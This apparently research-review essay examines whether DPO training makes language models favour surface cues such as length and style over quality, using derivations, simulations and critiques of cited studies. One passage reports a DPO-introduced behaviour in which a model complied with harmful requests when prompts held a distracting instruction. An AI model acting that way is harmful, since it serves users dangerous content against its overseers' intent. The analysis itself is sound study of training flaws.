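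The model can also put weight on length temporarily, before training reaches the optimum. In the row for 0.10, the first step gives length half as much weight as quality. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the weight on length rises to about a fifth of quality's final weight and then falls back to zero. An early rise in length is one of the expected signs of simplicity bias, but here it occurs in a linear model whose two features are equally easy to use.

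### How rare is the exception?

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that if $\mu_s$ or the cross-moment is nonzero, then the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero too. Their appendix defines "generically" to mean that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. The spurious weight is zero only when the two channels cancel exactly, as 0.10 and $0.5 \times 0.20$ do in the example. Randomly chosen values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would almost never produce this cancellation.

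Preference data don't arise that way, because the process that produces the labels ties $\mu$ to $\Sigma$. Let $D$ be the feature difference between two responses in the order an annotator sees them, and suppose that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(w^\top D)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the annotators' own weights in $w$. Reversing the sign of $D$ whenever the second response wins turns it into $\Delta\phi$, so

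$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\sigma(w^\top D) - 1)\,D\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma\,w$$

for small margins. The reversal leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, because both factors in every product change sign together. Substituting into the equation for the optimum gives $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\star = w$. DPO recovers the annotators' weights, and if annotators give length no weight, neither does DPO.

With annotator weights of 0.4 on quality and 0 on length, the formula gives mean differences of 0.20 and 0.10, matching the row with no reliance on length. The small-margin approximation is used here only to simplify the calculation. With unlimited data, logistic regression recovers the true weights at any margin if the model is correctly specified and no feature is an exact combination of the others.

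The supposedly rare case is therefore the expected one if annotators judge by quality alone and the model can see everything they judge by. Moya and colleagues themselves set the true weight on spurious features to zero. They avoid the consequence in their theorem by treating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as free quantities, and they point out that the theorem doesn't require Bradley-Terry annotators. The theorem is correct as stated, but a measure-zero argument can't establish whether real data fall under the exception, because that depends on how people or models produced the labels.

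Their simulations with linear models illustrate this, using data from three different processes. Each simulation has five causal features, five spurious features and 10,000 training pairs.

- In one, the researchers draw feature differences from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, and no annotator is involved. The bias is there because they put it there, and the learned weights come out close to the formula's prediction.
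- In another, the features are independent and the simulated annotator rewards both kinds. The model learns to reward the spurious ones, and in doing so it fits the annotator correctly.
- In the last, causal and spurious features are correlated and the annotator looks only at the causal ones. The argument above predicts a spurious weight of zero in the limit.

In that last simulation, the spurious weight rose past the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation to hold. Stopping before convergence could also produce such a gap. At their learning rate of 0.005 and beta of 0.5, the linear approximation implies that about 10% of the initial error remains at that point along a direction with a second moment of 0.5, and larger margins slow convergence further.

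The appendix also describes a synthetic dataset whose labels depend on the full feature difference, including the spurious part, even though the spurious features do not affect utility.

### What keeps weight on the cue

The cancellation fails whenever its assumptions do, and preference data give several reasons to expect that.

Annotators may reward length. Annotators who give quality a weight of 0.33 and length a weight of 0.13 would produce exactly the data in the row with a mean length difference of 0.15. DPO then reproduces their preferences. This may be why GPT-4o's labels led to longer answers than labels based on model size did.

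A cue can also predict the label for reasons unrelated to quality. In delta learning, the label depends on which model wrote the response, and length helps to identify the model. The context of a comparison can create a similar link between cue and label. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In Anthropic's HH data, annotators worked in either a helpfulness or a harmlessness mode, which shaped both the prompts they wrote and the responses they favoured. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by votes, each of the 18 communities writes and judges answers in its own way. Both answers in a pair come from the same community, so any trait they share cancels in $\Delta\phi$. The context matters when the answers differ in a trait such as formality and the community's taste decides which one wins.

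Perhaps the most important case for language models is one where the model measures quality poorly. In the row where length gets no weight, if independent noise with a second moment of 1 is added to the model's reading of quality, so that half of the variation in the reading is noise, the optimal weight on length rises from zero to two thirds of the weight on quality. If the model has no reading of quality, length receives a weight of 0.20, half the weight quality would have received. The annotators in this example ignore length, but length helps to estimate what they did look at, and an ideal classifier with the same noisy reading would rely on it just as much.

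This explanation leaves open why the reading is noisy, and two different causes can produce the same weight on length. The model may be able to extract correctness from a response but use length because it is easier to detect. It then relies on length more than an ideal classifier with the same input would, which is simplicity bias. Alternatively, the model may be too weak to check the answer, in which case using length is the best it can do.

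Training can also stop before the cancellation is complete. DPO runs are short, often a single pass through the data, and stopping early leaves some of the weight that the first steps put on length. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. The scale of a feature then matters, because measuring length in words instead of tens of words makes its first weight update ten times larger and the effect of that update on the margin a hundred times larger. When training stops early, a linear model therefore favours features with a wide numerical spread, which is its closest equivalent to availability.

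Finally, a cue may be indistinguishable from quality in the training data. A reward-learning example in Moya and colleagues has a spurious feature that is an exact copy of a causal feature with a true weight of 0.1. No amount of such data can separate the two. Gradient descent that starts from zero updates both weights identically, so each should end up with half of the total weight. The model can therefore learn the cue without any bias towards it, because the data contain no evidence against it.

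### Why more data does not help, and when reliance does harm

Moya and colleagues split a model's loss in deployment, relative to the best possible weights there, into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. Shift error is the gap between the optimum for the training distribution and the optimum for the deployment distribution, so it does not depend on sample size. In the row for 0.15, training on a small dataset might give length 20% or 60% as much weight as quality. A larger dataset brings the estimate closer to 40%, which is optimal for the training distribution but not for deployment.

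This applies only where the optimum gives weight to the cue. If the two channels cancel, more data moves the learned weight towards zero and does remove the reliance.

Given this, one of their linear experiments is puzzling. It draws labels from the causal features alone, sets the correlation with the spurious features at 0.75 and uses up to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy still levels off just below chance once the spurious features change sign, although a correctly specified fit should have learned to ignore those features and lost no accuracy. The researchers confined the weights to a ball of radius 1, which can keep weight on correlated cues, but the published settings are not enough to tell how much of the result this explains.

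Reliance on a cue does no harm to the ranking of pairs while the cue keeps its relation to quality. When that relation changes and the causal features do not, the average log-likelihood changes by approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{\text{deploy}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

In the row for 0.15, quality contributes 0.067 to the average margin and length contributes 0.020. If chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, the margin falls from 0.087 to 0.067. If rejected responses are instead longer by the same amount, it falls to 0.047. Even with no average difference, length varies from pair to pair and adds noise to the ranking.

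This notion of harm is better suited to a model that ranks responses than to one that writes them. A log-linear policy tilts its output towards every feature with positive weight, even if the data have not shifted. With beta at 0.1, the length weight in that row makes a response 3.8 times as likely, relative to the reference policy, as an equally good response one unit shorter. The model may still rank pairs from the original dataset well.

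### Strict training on hotels and hidden features

Moya and colleagues also tested what they call strict training in nonlinear models. Strict training uses only ordinary preference pairs. Their main alternative, tie training, adds ties, which are pairs of equal quality with random labels.

In one experiment, a fixed random network mixed the causal and spurious features together, and a small neural network scored the resulting inputs. After strict training, the small network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the cues agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. When the researchers reversed the correlation, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed roughly flat as the training set grew towards 128,000 pairs.

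The data alone may be enough to produce these numbers, though a preference for simple features could also produce them. The listed settings appear to make the main cue six times the hidden quality score plus noise of 0.15, while each of the ten causal features is the score plus noise of 1.0. If so, averaging the causal features estimates quality with a typical error of 0.32, while dividing the cue by six estimates it with a typical error of 0.025, so an ideal classifier would rely almost entirely on the cue.

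The experiment closest to real DPO used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was given descriptions of two hotels and had to choose the better one for a given traveller. A formula computed each hotel's utility from price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities, and the hotel with the higher utility was always the correct choice. Seven other attributes, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on utility but correlated closely with it in training. The model trained on 5,000 pairs for one epoch.

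| Relation between cues and utility at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% |
| Removed | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The model relied substantially on the cues, but not entirely. A model that used only the cues would have scored near 50% with the correlation removed and close to zero with it reversed, so this one had also learned something about price, distance and rating. The 74.00% figure is probably slightly wrong, because it should lie between the accuracies given in the same table for cases where the first hotel is better (74.48%) and cases where the second is (77.81%), but the drop is far too large for this to matter. A separate set of runs with five random seeds gave 64.1% under reversal, close to the main result.

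Although the labels here depend on utility alone, the spurious weight doesn't cancel, because utility is not in the model's input. The model has to infer it from several attributes and the traveller's needs, whereas each cue is a direct function of utility in training. This is the case of the noisy reading, with cues that are more informative than the model's own estimate of quality. Llama may also have been biased towards the cues before DPO, because recently renovated hotels with large staffs often are better. The results don't include the model's accuracy before DPO, which would help to separate that bias from the effect of DPO.

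In a summary for general readers, Moya and colleagues write that learned shortcuts help explain why chatbots sometimes give unnecessarily long answers. Their theory makes this plausible, but their experiments measure choices between options, not the length of a model's answers.

### Does DPO pick up cues more readily than other methods?

If reliance on surface cues comes from the data, other training methods should be vulnerable to it too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with artificial cues. Each dataset had two versions, one with the cue in 10% of the examples and the other with it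 in 90%. The table shows average accuracy for six of the nine datasets, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and artificial pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a set word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
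| Questions on a passage: answers come from its last 70% | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: chosen response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO's average accuracy changed by no more than three points on any of the nine datasets. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in maths and that SFT does better on questions about a passage. The second conclusion is about how accurate the methods were, but SFT's accuracy fell much more than DPO's with a stronger cue, dropping 36 points when the chosen response was always "no answer".

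These results don't show that DPO resists shortcuts, because DPO training may have barely changed the models. DPO ran for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT ran for three epochs at 0.00002. In the 10% versions of the four passage datasets, DPO's average accuracy was between 30.5% and 31.1% for every pattern, as we would expect if training had little effect. The study doesn't report the models' scores before training, which would show whether this was the case.

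Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on the cue. A model that adds a needless date to every answer has learned the cue, but a judge may still mark its answers correct. The score must fall only when the pattern replaces the content, as when the model responds "no answer" to everything. The 10% versions are not clean controls either, because Zhang and colleagues used far fewer pairs than that to train a reward model to prefer lists.

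All of these results can be explained without assuming that the network prefers simple features. In the hotel task and the experiment with hidden features, the cues probably predicted the label better than anything else the model could easily compute, so a classifier with no preference for simplicity would have used them too. Reliance on a cue is therefore not by itself evidence of simplicity bias.

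## Whether DPO favours surface cues because they are simple

The stronger claim about DPO is that models rely on length and formatting more than their predictive value justifies, because these cues are easier to extract than quality. If so, when two features predict the label equally well, the model should give more weight to the one that is easier to extract.

### What "simple" can mean

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary, so the simplest features are those where one threshold separates the classes. Morwani and colleagues instead call a trained network biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the rest of the input would have been enough to train another accurate network. They test this by combining the part of one input that lies along those directions with the rest of a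 second input. A biased network gives the combination the same output as the first input.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) measures simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a predictor. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li et al., 2026) defines simplicity bias as an optimiser's tendency to learn simpler features earlier.

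Length is simple in most of these senses. It is a single number, and one threshold on the difference in length gives a short, usable rule. Some other surface cues are more complicated. A rule that recognises twenty different models by their characteristic phrases uses only style but takes a long description. Defining "simple" as "learned early" is also awkward here, because it makes it circular to say that a model learned length early because length is simple.

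What counts as simple also depends on the model that training starts from. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge that shortens some descriptions, and DPO starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues, from theory and experiments, that pretraining a model to fill in missing words makes it more robust to spurious cues from individual words. For a pretrained model, a wrong capital city may be about as easy to detect as a longer answer, while an error in the middle of a proof may be much harder to detect. Results from networks trained from scratch may therefore not carry over to DPO.

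### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The best-known evidence for an extreme bias comes from Shah and colleagues, who built datasets in which they controlled the simplicity of every feature. In one, each example has 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five regions, so separating them takes four thresholds. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself. They then rotated the data at random so that the network's inputs no longer matched individual coordinates.

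Shuffling some of the coordinates between test examples shows which ones a trained network used. Performance fell to chance when the simple coordinate was shuffled, but shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. The networks also relied only on the digit when classifying images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In a dataset without any linear feature, they relied on a coordinate with five regions and ignored those with seven, so they relied on whatever was simplest in the data.

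An ideal classifier could use any of the features in these datasets, so ignoring the complex ones does not reduce accuracy on similar data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples. A classifier using only that coordinate could then reach at most 95% accuracy, while the other coordinates still allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate, so they relied on it more than accuracy justified. Supporting the claim that DPO favours surface cues because they are simple would require an equivalent result for DPO.

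Morwani and colleagues proved a related theorem for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a single feature separates the classes linearly with a large enough gap, and the features are independent within each class, the network ends up using only that feature, no matter how many others could separate the classes with a nonlinear boundary. The proof assumes that training converges, along with other technical conditions. Preference data rarely meet the theorem's main condition, that a single feature separates the classes linearly. Even in Curci and colleagues' single-pair data, length identified the chosen response at most 87% of the time. The closest match is the generator pair they selected as an extreme case, where style features together separated chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly.

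One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation. Once a network gets an example right using one feature, that example contributes little to later updates, so the gradient is too small for the network to learn the example's other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a two-layer network that classifies points in a plane. In one arrangement of the points, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. If the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone can separate the classes, the network ignores the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

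*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones. This can happen even when the features are equally simple. If length differs in nearly every preference pair but a subtle factual error appears in only one pair out of fifty, DPO could favour length because it is common.

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently, which comes closest to the definition of simplicity bias used here, and found that availability can outweigh predictivity. In natural image datasets, standard vision models also relied on incidental features more than was statistically justified. These findings make simplicity bias in DPO plausible, but the experiments were very different from DPO, which starts from a pretrained language model and makes a single pass through data with noisy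 labels.

### When more data moves a network off a shortcut

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, one can first send a predictor and then send the corrections that it needs. For a predictor $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected total cost is, apart from a constant,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the predictor's description length and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the true probabilities. A simple shortcut has a small $L$, and a more accurate but complicated predictor has a small $D$. The accurate one becomes the better choice when

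$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{accurate}}) - L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - D(p_{\text{accurate}})}$$

Suppose length identifies the chosen response in 60% of pairs and quality does so in 70%. Encoding each label takes 0.971 bits with the length rule and 0.881 with the quality rule, a difference of 0.090 bits. If the quality rule itself takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total after about 112,000 pairs. If quality identifies the chosen response in only 65% of pairs, this takes about 271,000 pairs. The 10,000-bit figure is invented, and the real one would be very hard to measure for a pretrained model.

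To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple spurious cue. A watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns was a complicated one, because the networks had to memorise the patterns to use it. As the dataset grew, the networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. They first switched from colour to shape, and could later switch from shape to the watermark when the watermark predicted the label better.

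This can be reconciled with Moya and colleagues' conclusion that more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut, because the effect of more data depends on how well the cue and quality each predict the label. More data helps if quality is the better predictor and the network had relied on the cue because it was easier to learn. It doesn't help if the cue is the better predictor, as length probably is in the Qwen3 data that Curci and colleagues built. With enough data of that kind, a model might even learn complicated patterns that distinguish the two generators.

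The compression account also changes what "bias" means. An ideal compressor is right to choose the short rule on a small dataset, but that choice is a mistake by the standard of Hermann and colleagues' ideal classifier, which knows the true distribution.

### Two equally predictive features in DPO's loss

DPO's logistic loss can produce some of these effects without a deep network. Take two features in the log-linear policy and write $c_i = \beta\,\tilde\theta_i\,\Delta\phi_i$ for the contribution of feature $i$ to the reward margin $m = c_1 + c_2$. If every pair has the same feature differences and training takes small steps, each contribution grows at a rate proportional to

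$$(\Delta\phi_i)^2\,\sigma(-m)$$

If one feature is three times as large as another, its contribution therefore grows nine times as fast. Both features share the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

At that point the larger feature contributes 3.6 and the smaller one 0.4. On its own, the smaller feature would have reached 1.6 in the same time. The larger feature's contribution has shrunk the gradient that the smaller one learns from, which is gradient starvation in a linear model. In this example both features favour the preferred response in every pair, so no pair reduces either feature's weight, and the nine-to-one ratio remains however long training continues.

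Noisy labels change the outcome. Suppose each feature favours the chosen response in 75% of pairs, independently of the other. At the optimum, both features now contribute $\ln 3$, about 1.10, whatever their scale. The table shows each contribution during training, calculated by following the gradient in small steps. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Larger feature | Smaller feature | Ratio |
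|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Optimum | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

A model tested at time 2 would appear strongly biased towards the larger feature, but further training removes this bias. Real DPO runs are short, so the early imbalance could matter in practice. Reducing it would require longer training or a higher learning rate, neither of which would remove a bias in the final solution.

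The head start can be larger in deeper models. Gangavarapu and colleagues analyse a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different tokens. There, the weight $v$ on a feature of strength $\lambda$ grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2 v^2$. Because growth depends on the current weight, the weight barely changes for a long time and then rises quickly. Doubling the feature's strength cuts this plateau to about a quarter of its length.

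They also tried to even out learning in real language models by repeating or augmenting the training examples whose loss stayed high. This improved accuracy on maths problems by up to 18% in relative terms. The models learned from worked solutions, not preference pairs, and the gain doesn't show that they had been using shortcuts before.

### The early peak in Park and colleagues' run

The observation most often cited for simplicity bias in DPO comes from Park and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH dialogues for two epochs with beta at 0.1. Within the first 10% of an epoch, its answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

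A second run added a length penalty to the loss. Its answers grew little, if at all, while its win rate rose steadily and ended above the standard run's. Its final answers were almost half as long as the standard run's, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Park and colleagues hypothesise that standard DPO quickly increases length, which the judge rewards, and then fails to learn more complex features of the data. Limiting length, on this account, gives the model time to learn them.

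Gradient starvation would produce this sequence, but length is too weak a predictor in HH to deprive other features of gradient. The chosen response is longer in about 51.5% of HH pairs, by the rough estimate from average lengths. A model that used only which response was longer could reduce the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6927. Even if the true figure were 55%, the loss would fall only to 0.688, and the gradient weight on the pairs it ordered correctly would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, leaving nearly all of the gradient for other features. The size of the length difference may predict more than its direction, but Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little relation to length on the dataset's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites that result in describing DPO's length bias as a vulnerability that appears outside the training distribution.

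GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate longer answers higher, which could explain part of the curve. A rapid increase in length would raise the win rate early, whatever else the model had learned. If extra length stops improving the ratings once answers are long enough, the win rate would level off too. This does not easily explain the regularised run, which scored higher with much shorter answers.

Another possible explanation is that the standard run drifted much further from the reference policy, which may have damaged its answers enough to cancel whatever it was learning about quality. The length penalty also changes how much each pair contributes to the gradient, so the two runs differ in more than output length.

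A better test would track accuracy during training on held-out pairs in which both responses are the same length. If learning about length had kept the model from learning about quality, the standard run would stop improving on these pairs while the regularised run kept improving. Park and colleagues do not report this measurement, and the comparison covers one dataset and one model size.

Training losses suggest a different account of early training. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), which proposes weighting the beginning of a response more heavily in DPO, compared the DPO loss on 1,000 random pairs. Losses were high when the chosen response was the longer one and low when it was the shorter one. The paper infers that DPO concentrates on the high-loss pairs and so makes long responses more likely. This could happen even if DPO did not favour simple features.

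The result also fits poorly with the idea that models learn length first, because a model that had learned "longer is better" should soon have a low loss on pairs where the longer response won. The reversal may occur because DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. In the earlier example of a 200-token chosen response and a 50-token rejected one, if training has made each token slightly less probable instead of slightly more, the margin becomes −0.3 and the gradient weight is 0.57. The weight would be 0.43 if the shorter response had been chosen.

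### Style features inside the model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for shortcuts in a model's internal activity. They trained with SimPO rather than DPO. Both methods learn from preference pairs, but SimPO has no reference policy, averages log probabilities over tokens and adds a target margin.

They began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations at one layer into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken these features. A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" features concerned punctuation, lists and Markdown, and "alignment" features concerned ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the training loss. The shares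 after training in the table are calculated from the relative changes they report.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style share of active features, before and after | 19.4% → 49.5% | 11.7% → 41.7% |
| Alignment share, before and after | 22.8% → 12.9% | 19.2% → 8.8% |
| Loss before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
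| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in loss, while switching off the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model the figures were 21% and 6%, and more than half of the improvement remained with both sets of changes switched off. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation trains models to treat presentation as a proxy for quality.

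The comparison is of limited use because ethics, safety and honesty are only part of quality. Whether an answer is correct, relevant or complete may depend on features in neither group. The study also doesn't measure how well the features predict the preference labels, so it can't show that the adapter used style more than the labels warranted.

The adapter also badly damaged the models. The 9B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its grade-school maths score fell from 75.7 to zero. A 9B model that SimPO's developers fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 77.8 on the same maths test. Training the adapter evidently produced a different solution from ordinary training.

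The most suggestive result came from retraining the adapter without access to the style features. The 9B model reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as the original 2.46, while the 2B model reached only 3.90. In the 9B model, other features could therefore lower the loss nearly as much, yet the unrestricted adapter had relied heavily on style. This would fit a simplicity bias if the other features were harder to use. But the automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human annotators, so some of the replacement features may have been style features that it missed.

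The shares of active features are weaker evidence than the losses, because a feature can account for more of the variation inside a network without having a larger effect on its output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two independent facts about 32 binary inputs: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer, and that share kept growing while the network was learning the harder one. Training the network on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

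### Why a change along few directions need not be stylistic

Other researchers describe DPO's effect as a shift along a small number of directions. For a choice between two next tokens, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, start from the identity

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h(x),\, e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \rangle$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's final hidden state and $e_y$ is the output vector for token $y$. The quickest way to widen the gap is to move the hidden state along the difference between the two output vectors. They draw on work by Raina and colleagues to approximate the whole effect of DPO as adding nearly the same vector to the hidden state for every prompt.

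Jafari and colleagues point out that the identity gives a different direction for each pair of tokens, so getting a single direction for all pairs requires a further approximation. They also note that when comparing two full responses, the identity is exact only at the first position where they differ.

Even if DPO did amount to a shift along one direction, it might have changed more than the model's style. Such a shift can be stylistic, as when it makes answers longer by lowering the probability of the token that ends a response, but it can also change substantive behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) derived a vector from a behaviour that DPO had introduced, in which the model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distracting instruction. Adding the vector to the pre-DPO model raised its rate of harmful responses on such prompts from near zero to 29%.

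Style can also be hard to separate from substance. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained single vectors to study how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's vector pointed towards tokens such as "Step", "final" and "solution". These words look like formatting, but writing out steps can help a model reach the right answer.

Concentrated weight updates are no better evidence that DPO favours surface cues because they are simple. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared DPO on real preferences with DPO on data in which half the preferences were randomly swapped. The updates had the same shape and directions. Swapping half the labels at random leaves no feature that predicts the winner, so the main directions of the update can't represent a learned preference for length or quality. Training on scrambled text produced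 the most concentrated update. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also explains why DPO changes relatively few weights without referring to style, using the logistic loss and the geometry of the gradients.

In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the weight changes that DPO made for helpfulness and for verbosity were nearly perpendicular in most layers. This might mean that a model can become more helpful without becoming wordier. But unrelated directions in such a large space would also be nearly perpendicular, so the result is weak evidence without a comparison with chance.

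### A test with matched features

Testing the claim requires an experiment in which a surface cue and a quality feature predict the label equally well and differ only in availability. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published one for DPO. The experiment could use maths questions with checkable answers. Each pair would contain one right and one wrong answer, and only one of the two would have the cue. If each feature predicted the label in 75% of 10,000 pairs, the pairs would divide as follows.

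| | Right answer chosen | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Response with the cue chosen | 5,625 | 1,875 |
| Response without the cue chosen | 1,875 | 625 |

An ideal classifier gives both features equal weight, as in the optimum calculated above. On a new pair in which only the wrong answer has the cue, it scores the two answers equally. A DPO model with simplicity bias would assign the higher implicit reward to the wrong answer in clearly more than half of such pairs.

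Several controls would make the result interpretable.

- A second model should learn from pairs in which only correctness predicts the label. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones afterwards, the first model's reliance on the cue may reflect inability.
- The cue should mark the chosen response in half of the runs and the rejected one in the other half, to cancel any taste the model had before DPO.
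- Length is a poor first choice of cue, because the sum over tokens affects it directly. Bold type in one response and italics in the other would keep the number of tokens nearly equal.
- Training should continue until the balance between the features stops changing, since equally predictive features can look unequal early on.

The researchers could then make the cue more prominent, or the questions harder, without changing the labels. If the model relied more on the cue, availability would be the cause. The features need to be matched beforehand because measuring availability in a trained network would not separate it from the cue's correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability increased with that correlation.

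Existing DPO experiments each lack some part of this design. In Moya and colleagues' hotel task, the cues and quality were probably not equally predictive, and in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, no quality feature competed with the cue.

*ROSE* (2022) tests text classifiers with a probe designed by Warstadt and colleagues, in which the training data fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well and the test data show which one the model learned. In one version, the linguistic rule concerns a sentence's grammatical construction and the surface rule concerns its length. Models trained with the paper's selective fine-tuning method relied more on the linguistic rule than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning did. Reliance on length therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, even when the data favour neither rule.

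*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning tend to rely on features that are easier to extract. Its prompts contain a true feature and a spurious one, and the tasks differ in how easily a model can detect each. In one task, the true feature is whether the first 11 tokens contain an even number of spaces, which is practically impossible for the model to extract, and the spurious feature is a dash at the start. A DPO version would have to put both features in the responses, because a property of the prompt alone cancels out of the margin.

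## How a small preference for length becomes much longer output

Chosen responses in the HH and TL;DR datasets are on average only three or four tokens longer than rejected ones. Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were much longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected responses, with lengths well outside the usual range of the data, and lower betas gave longer answers.

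Other experiments found smaller increases. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on UltraFeedback, and its answers to AlpacaEval prompts grew from 262 to 372 tokens. Llama3-8B-Instruct stayed at about 420 tokens, perhaps because its developers had already trained it with both RLHF and DPO. The same Llama model did become wordier in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which also used UltraFeedback.

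| Starting model | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, own SFT | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | +8% |
| Llama3-8B, own SFT | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Qwen2-7B, own SFT | 173 | 204 | +18% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | +17% |

These are also AlpacaEval lengths. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the answers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct became shorter after DPO, falling from 359 to 321 tokens.

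### How beta amplifies a small preference

If each extra token adds $w$ to the reward, then under the optimal policy each one multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference by $\exp(w/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, a slight preference for length can therefore become a strong one.

The log-linear model gives a rough value for $w$. With length as the only feature and small margins, the optimum is

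$$w = \frac{2\mu}{\Sigma}$$

In HH, the mean length difference $\mu$ is 3.9 tokens, and the mean squared difference $\Sigma$ is about 10,900 if the two lengths in a pair are independent. These values give a weight of $w \approx 0.00072$, at which a response 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one wins 51.8% of the time.

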